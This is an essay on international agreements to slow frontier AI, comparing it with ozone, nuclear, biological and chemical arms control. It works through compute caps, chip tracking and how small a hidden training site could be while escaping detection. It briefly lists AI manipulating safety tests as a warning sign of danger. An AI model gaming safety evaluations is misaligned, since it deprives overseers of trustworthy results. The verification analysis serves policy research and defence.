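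The treaty has had violations too. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Researchers detected the violation from air samples, without entering a factory, but only about six years after emissions began to rise.

### Nuclear weapons: who disarms first, and who inspects

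In June 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the two proposals.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
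| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | Survey of Soviet resources | Ban on atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After a control system is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment of violators | International, with no veto in the Security Council | Under each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

Baruch's order of steps would have let the United States learn the Soviet Union's secrets and then abandon the process, having given up little. The United States would have had to disarm under Gromyko's order before it could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

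Smaller steps can limit what each side risks at once, but they work better for weapons than for information. If a rival breaks the agreement halfway through, a country can stop dismantling its bombs, but it cannot take back a map of its mines and factories. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Stalin may not have wanted a deal anyway. He had started a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's opinion, given 40 years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The two countries' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

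*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds the same difficulty in later negotiations. A treaty needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but monitoring can also show a rival where to attack. Most Cold War agreements therefore covered only weapons that each side could watch without the other's help. In 1972 the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit warheads, which they could not. The United States and the Soviet Union both fitted more warheads to each missile.

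The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. The New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, though the end of the Cold War probably explains much of the fall.

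The inspections did not last. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes how Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023, after the collapse of the INF Treaty and two agreements on conventional forces. New START expired in February 2026. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty but did not leave until 2019, which gives this argument some support. But a commentary in War on the Rocks points out that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, and the INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles for decades before it failed.

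The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It has 191 members, counting North Korea. The treaty lets five members keep their nuclear weapons, and the others promise not to make any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the others' nuclear material with measurements, seals, cameras and samples. They aim to notice if 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, goes missing.

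This is difficult at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth, so inspectors cannot rely on measurement alone. They may also miss undeclared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside inspected facilities until the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997 an additional protocol has given inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. But inspectors cannot keep a country in the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 or 20 that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by 1975.

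### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and has nearly 190 members. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused country may have a veto there.

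The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise until after President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

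How much detection a treaty needs depends on the temptation to cheat. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a condition for a simple arrangement in which all sides hold back until someone catches a violation and then return to racing for good. Suppose a cheat gains *G* in one period, loses *v* in every later period if the agreement collapses, and faces a chance *p* of detection. Each period counts for δ times as much as the one before it. Restraint holds when

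*G*/*v* ≤ *p*δ/(1 − δ).

If a government gains twice as much from cheating as it loses in a period of collapse, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, the chance of detection must be at least 22% to deter it. A government that put its chance of being caught at 5% would cheat. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as they catch enough of them.

From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The objection has some force, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and the production methods are valuable to competitors.

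### Chemical weapons: inspection with industry's help

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

Inspectors also make routine visits to private chemical plants to compare production with what the company has declared. If one member suspects another, it can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, at very short notice. The host may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets, but must then make every reasonable effort to address the concern in another way. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence sources, provoking a demand in return, or strengthening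 the suspect's position if inspectors find nothing.

Chemical companies helped design the routine inspections and tested them at their own plants. They wanted to distance their business from poison gas. As with CFCs, trade restrictions also gave them a financial reason to support the treaty, because the convention limits trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The American trade association behind Responsible Care estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out.

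The convention did not prevent Syria from using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for further attacks. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) cites a 2023 briefing in which a UN official told the Security Council that Syria's declaration was still inaccurate. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia had used its Security Council veto to protect its ally. The United States has also accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

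### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Air samples reveal large breaches, slowly | High for missiles, lower for small plants | Very low | Good at declared plants, poor elsewhere | High for large data centres, low for the work inside |
| Civilian value of the technology | Replaceable | Mainly electricity and medicine | High | High | High and growing |
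| Main actors | A few large producers | Two superpowers, now nine armed states | Thousands of laboratories | Thousands of plants | A few developers, mostly in two countries |
| Private firms | Sold the substitutes | Mostly under state control | Wary of inspection | Helped to design inspections | Lead development |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Increasing | Slow | New models within months |

Satellite images can reveal a very large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check independently. AI has no equivalent test to show in advance whether a system will cause harm. Limiting only the number of chips could also repeat a problem with SALT I, which capped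 missile launchers but left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, because developers would try to get more capability out of each chip.

Civilian value makes inspection harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Arms control failed for almost every technology that was widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology is less widely used, so inspectors learn less about the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. AI as a whole resembles drones and cyber weapons in both respects. Training frontier models is a narrower activity, though the same data centres may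 also serve banks or the army.

The small number of frontier developers would help a treaty on AI, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it almost for free, which nobody can do with plutonium. Developers also have no substitute to sell in place of more capable models. The closest thing they have is their existing models, which they could keep selling under a slowdown that bound everyone.

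Speed may be the hardest problem. Governments spent about 12 years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it took another four to enter into force. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) warns that such treaties may be too slow for AI. Rapid change also strengthens the temptation to cheat. If a year of secret work could bring a lasting lead, a cheater has less reason to care about the years that follow. In the earlier example, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 22% to 86%. At 0.6, even certain detection is not enough. Treaties can be quicker, however. Barrett notes that members of the Montreal Protocol adjusted or amended it seven times in its first 11 years.

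The best argument that the comparison misleads is that states might give up more by limiting AI than they did under these treaties. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add much less strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack. A superpower with thousands of warheads could therefore give some up, or overlook a small violation, without much danger. Chemical weapons are of limited use against a protected army, and CFCs had replacements. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so states that joined a treaty limiting it would forgo an advantage that might keep growing.

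The best reply is that this value depends partly on how dangerous governments believe the race to be. In the two-lab example, a lab that expected a severe enough disaster worked carefully even against a fast rival. Hatz reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. If the United States and China both concluded that racing endangered them, they would gain less by cheating and could accept less certain detection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects governments to tolerate more burdensome verification as AI's security risks become more pressing. By Hatz's account, Baker also thinks the technical problems may be manageable if governments concentrate on chips and prepare inspection methods early.

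This reply is persuasive about what could make a treaty possible, but less so about timing. Governments do not yet agree on how dangerous AI is. After Hiroshima they had clear evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, but still took 23 years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

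## Draft AI treaties and how compliance could be checked

Researchers have begun drafting AI treaties before governments agree on the danger. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) adapted principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention into a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Newer proposals differ in what they would limit, and so in what each country would have to check about its rivals.

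| Design | What it limits | What a rival has to check | What a cheat risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on large training runs | Compute used in training, and some research | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Conditional pact | Specified development steps, once agreed warning signs appear | Test results and research inside companies | Penalties meant to outweigh the gain |
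| Certified regulators | Trade with countries whose AI regulators fall short | Whether each regulator does its job | Loss of chips and export markets |
| Managed slowdown | The speed of AI development, over more than a decade | Chips, training and research | Loss of its newest computers |
| Threatened sabotage | Nothing by agreement | How close a rival is to dominance | Cyberattacks, or at worst a military strike |

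### Five designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest of these proposals. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. They want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it can be made safe, which they think could take decades.

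The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, though people could still use existing ones. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and press other countries to join.

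Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up benefits from better AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a short slowdown would deal with it, has much less reason to accept them.

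A conditional pact would require less of governments at first. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast to proceed. Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. The governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified work.

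Under a conditional pact, it would be hard to decide whether a sign has appeared. The first country to show one is probably the leader, which has the most to lose by admitting it. Anthropic and METR disagreed about one such sign in 2026, even though METR had seen the company's private data. Two rival governments would have less data and less goodwill. Chip use is the easiest of Wagman's signs for an outsider to measure, so the pact would still need much of the inspection that a ban needs.

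In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify national regulators rather than companies or models. Aviation has a similar system, in which a UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to import goods made with their AI. The import ban would face the same enforcement problem as the one the Montreal Protocol's members dropped. Certification also depends on regulators being honest about their own companies, and Washington and Beijing each doubt that the other's regulators would be. The scheme might work better for bringing other countries into an agreement those two had already made.

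*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in summer 2026, describes a managed slowdown. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Companies publish their research, so nobody can hide a breakthrough. Each country puts its newest computers where the other can reach them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but includes no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because two governments with perfect information could still disagree about whether to allow the next model.

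*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that states might restrain one another without a treaty. If a state seemed close to building AI that it could use to dominate the others or might lose control of, its rivals could sabotage the project by secretly corrupting a training run or, at worst, bombing a data centre. Expecting this, no state would try to build such AI. The paper calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

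Deterrence of this kind doesn't require states to sign an agreement or trust each other, and they might resort to sabotage anyway. But nobody knows how to recognise a rival on the verge of AI dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A mistaken strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war. Deterrence also works only if states can see what their rivals are building, so it requires much of the same information as a treaty. Scher and colleagues also keep disruption as a last resort, but their treaty would state what is forbidden and let a country show inspectors that it had complied.

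### Finding and counting the chips

Most of these designs rely on checking computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, calls it one of the most promising things to verify because frontier AI requires it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a treaty should ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but that nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a rule. Large training runs therefore serve as a rough proxy for dangerous AI.

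Inspectors could track new chips fairly easily because production is so concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it until a monitored data centre installed it. If they lost track of a factory's output, governments could halt production there.

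Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but located only about 15% of them in specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Even if both governments declared their chips honestly, each would suspect the other of hiding some.

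A data centre also gives itself away by its heat and its electricity use. To see how large a secret project would have to be, assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Together, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They reach 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

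or about 290 days, and draw 14 megawatts (MW). With 100,000 chips the same run takes 29 days and draws 140 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the training limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues and in three other proposals, *Building the Pause Button*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. Under the same assumptions, the number of chips needed to exceed the limit in 290 days varies a thousandfold across the four proposals.

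| Runs banned above | Proposal | Chips needed | Power | How the site looks from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 100 | 0.14 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 10²⁵ | *Building the Pause Button* | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10²⁶ | None of the four | 10,000 | 14 MW | Large cooling equipment on an oddly small building |
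| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 100,000 | 140 MW | A large site that is difficult to conceal |

Satellites work well only for finding larger data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. This is a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the result also assumes that nobody is hiding a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

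Electricity records have the same limitation. Data centres draw steady power day and night, unlike most businesses, but cryptocurrency mines do too. By one estimate there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in the world, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses have loads similar to a data centre of that size. The records also come from utilities, which a cheating government could order to falsify them.

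The lower the limit, the more a treaty has to rely on a complete register of chips. This explains the 16-chip rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At the assumed speed, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²², the level at which monitoring is supposed to start.

### Checking what a data centre is doing

An inspector who finds 100,000 chips still has to determine whether they are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). The simplest check is to switch the chips off and make sure they stay off. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide by working alongside staff, questioning them and examining the hardware. But companies and governments would want to keep using their data centres, so much of the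 research is on ways to check chips while they run.

Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps the training code, the data and regular snapshots of the model.
3. Inspectors read the records on a random sample of chips, and the owner has to show which declared training run produced each fingerprint.
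4. Inspectors repeat a short stretch of that run, starting from one snapshot, and check that they arrive at the next.

Repeating a few stretches of a run takes far less computing power than repeating all of it, and inspectors need to sample only a small number of chips. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, whether the company had 30,000 chips or 300,000. A sample of 25 would give a 22% chance of detection, which was enough to deter cheating in the earlier treaty example. All this assumes that the inspectors know about every chip and that the owner cannot falsify the records.

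Tamper-resistant hardware is supposed to prevent that kind of falsification. A chip could sign its own records, report its location, or stop working unless it received a fresh licence. But rivals may not trust each other's chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The owner also has years to tamper with the chip unsupervised. Scher and colleagues note that owners could also refuse to install the necessary updates.

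Network taps, which are devices attached to a data centre's cables, avoid some of this distrust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable to the outside world to compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The operator keeps the data and the inspector gets only the hashes. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to submit the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator claims that a particular model answered customers' questions, the facility can run that model on the same questions and compare the answers.

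Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that such taps would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the chips inside is harder and would probably have to be phased in. Without it, an operator might use most of its chips to answer customers and secretly train a model with the rest. Inspectors would therefore also need other evidence, such as power measurements showing how hard the chips were working.

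Checking that a data centre only runs approved models is easier than checking that it trains new ones within agreed limits. *Plan A* recommends starting with the easier check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into the easier check, because it supports only a complete pause on training. A treaty that allowed some training would require companies to give up less, but inspectors would need the harder check.

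People may reveal secret projects that the instruments fail to detect. Suppose each member of a project has a 1% chance per year of informing the other side, independently of the others. A project with 200 staff has an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 staff has an 18% chance. In practice, these chances are not independent, because fear and loyalty affect everyone on a project at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, but its first senior defector reached Britain only in 1989, some 15 years after the programme greatly expanded. Treaties can protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview researchers, but the US government may doubt that such protections would work in China, and the Chinese government may assume that American intelligence is recruiting the people interviewed.

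### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A limit on training compute becomes less protective every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The secret project in the worked example would then need 100 chips instead of 10,000, which would fit in a container that satellites could not distinguish from any other.

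Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another invention on that scale could make a treaty's limit obsolete before the members could meet to revise it.

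For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more capable general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews and intelligence. Medium-sized training runs would be allowed to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the draft and probably the least reliable, because a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips and write the result on a page.

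AI may do much of this research itself. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that controls on training would no longer be enough once AI could substantially automate AI development, since people could then use existing models to find better algorithms. Anthropic stated in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, so that point may have arrived. A data centre could pass every inference check while thousands of copies of an approved model designed its successor. Inspectors would need to know what the models were working on as well as which models were running.

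### Which methods are ready

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published for the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, is the most direct attempt by American and Chinese researchers to work out what each side could accept. They turn broad safety goals into specific claims that an outsider can check, and discuss three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They conclude that the mechanisms "vary in maturity", and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with officials and industry. Their findings therefore support developing the tools jointly, but don't show that a full system is ready to use.

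David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would later let the data centres restart. On this view, the tools affect how disruptive a pause would be more than whether anyone could check compliance.

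*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes more optimistically that states could check many kinds of agreement without speculative technology, though some would require large investments first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once, so flaws in any one layer matter less.

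Trials are still small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps and re-computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment on racks of H100s, and the team publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo sells this kind of engineering, so it benefits if the field grows, but tests by outside attackers are the right sort of evidence. Nobody has yet made the large step from a rack to a data centre with 100,000 chips and a hostile owner.

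### Inspection and secrecy

As in earlier arms control, giving inspectors enough access to detect cheating can also expose secrets. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, what its customers are doing or where the site is vulnerable to attack.

Limits on how much data a monitoring device can send out protect a model's weights much better than they protect training methods. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. At one megabyte a day, stealing the model would take about 5,500 years, but a new training method might fit into one day's transmission. An inspectors' facility that re-runs part of the training must also receive the code, which may be the company's most valuable secret.

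*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes sending the data to an evaluation facility that releases only an answer in an agreed form. The inspector relies on the facility to be accurate, and the company relies on it to reveal nothing else, so each side needs to examine its design. Repeated calculations and cross-checks make the facility harder to rig. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such proofs would remove the need for a trusted facility, but for large models they have usually taken far more computing than the work they certify.

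Plan A deals with secrecy by having companies publish their research. Publication would also make racing less attractive, as it did in Gan's model. But it would give everyone the leader's advances, including countries and criminals outside the agreement.

Military computing is the hardest case. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons. Governments would probably want to exempt military data centres as well. But a single exemption might defeat the treaty, because one site with 100,000 of the chips in the worked example could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month.

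### Terms that rivals might accept

Competition is a reason to start a treaty with only a few members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A treaty between the two would therefore give them time to bring in others. It would also need early cooperation from the places that supply chips and chipmaking machines, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so the list of members could be contentious.

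Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who also worked on Plan A, suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States might start by regulating its own companies. They argue that this would also slow Chinese companies that copy American models or steal American advances.

Reciprocal steps limit what either side can lose at once. Each country might put a tenth of its chips under monitoring, check the other's tenth and then continue. If one stopped cooperating after the first round, the other could take back control of its chips but not an algorithm it had revealed, so the steps should begin with counts of chips and sealed machines and leave inspection of code until last. A joint trial would be an even smaller first step. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet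 scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. That experiment helped later arms control. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends using the new US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures for AI.

The follower also needs a reason to join, as Salib and Goldstein argued about China. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, concessions that Washington would reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

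Whether any terms could satisfy both the United States and China depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 to the two countries together, and that in a race the United States expects to get 70 and China 30 unless a disaster destroys everything. If both put the chance of disaster at 20%, racing is worth 56 to the United States and 24 to China. A deal that removed the danger would leave the full 100 to divide, so each country could get what it expected from racing, with 20 left over. If both put the chance at 2%, only 2 would be left over, and the losses from delay, inspection and leaked secrets could easily exceed that. Friedman's objection is therefore very strong if the governments think the danger is small, and much weaker if they come to fear it.

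The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former State Department expert on arms control with Russia, rates the Chinese government's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low. Wagman agrees that the United States and China do not trust each other, but thinks an agreement could work without trust if cheating were easy enough to detect and had serious enough consequences. Such an agreement would depend less on promises and more on inspection, for which the small trials of 2026 are not yet sufficient.

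Countries also need to know what happens if one of them leaves. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. If an AI treaty had the same rule, a country could give notice, restart 100,000 chips and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations two months before it left. The notice period would protect the others only if the chips stayed sealed or monitored until it ended. Destroying the chips would give much longer warning, since Scher and colleagues think rebuilding the chips and the industry behind them might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI.

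Plan A would let each side seize or disable the other's newest computers if the deal collapsed. This would discourage leaving, but it would also give a government a reason to act before its rival in a crisis. A treaty could instead tie the exit rules to the inspectors' findings. If inspectors reported a serious violation, the other members could leave at once and restart their chips. A member that wanted to leave without such a finding would have to keep its chips sealed through a notice period longer than the training run it might be planning.
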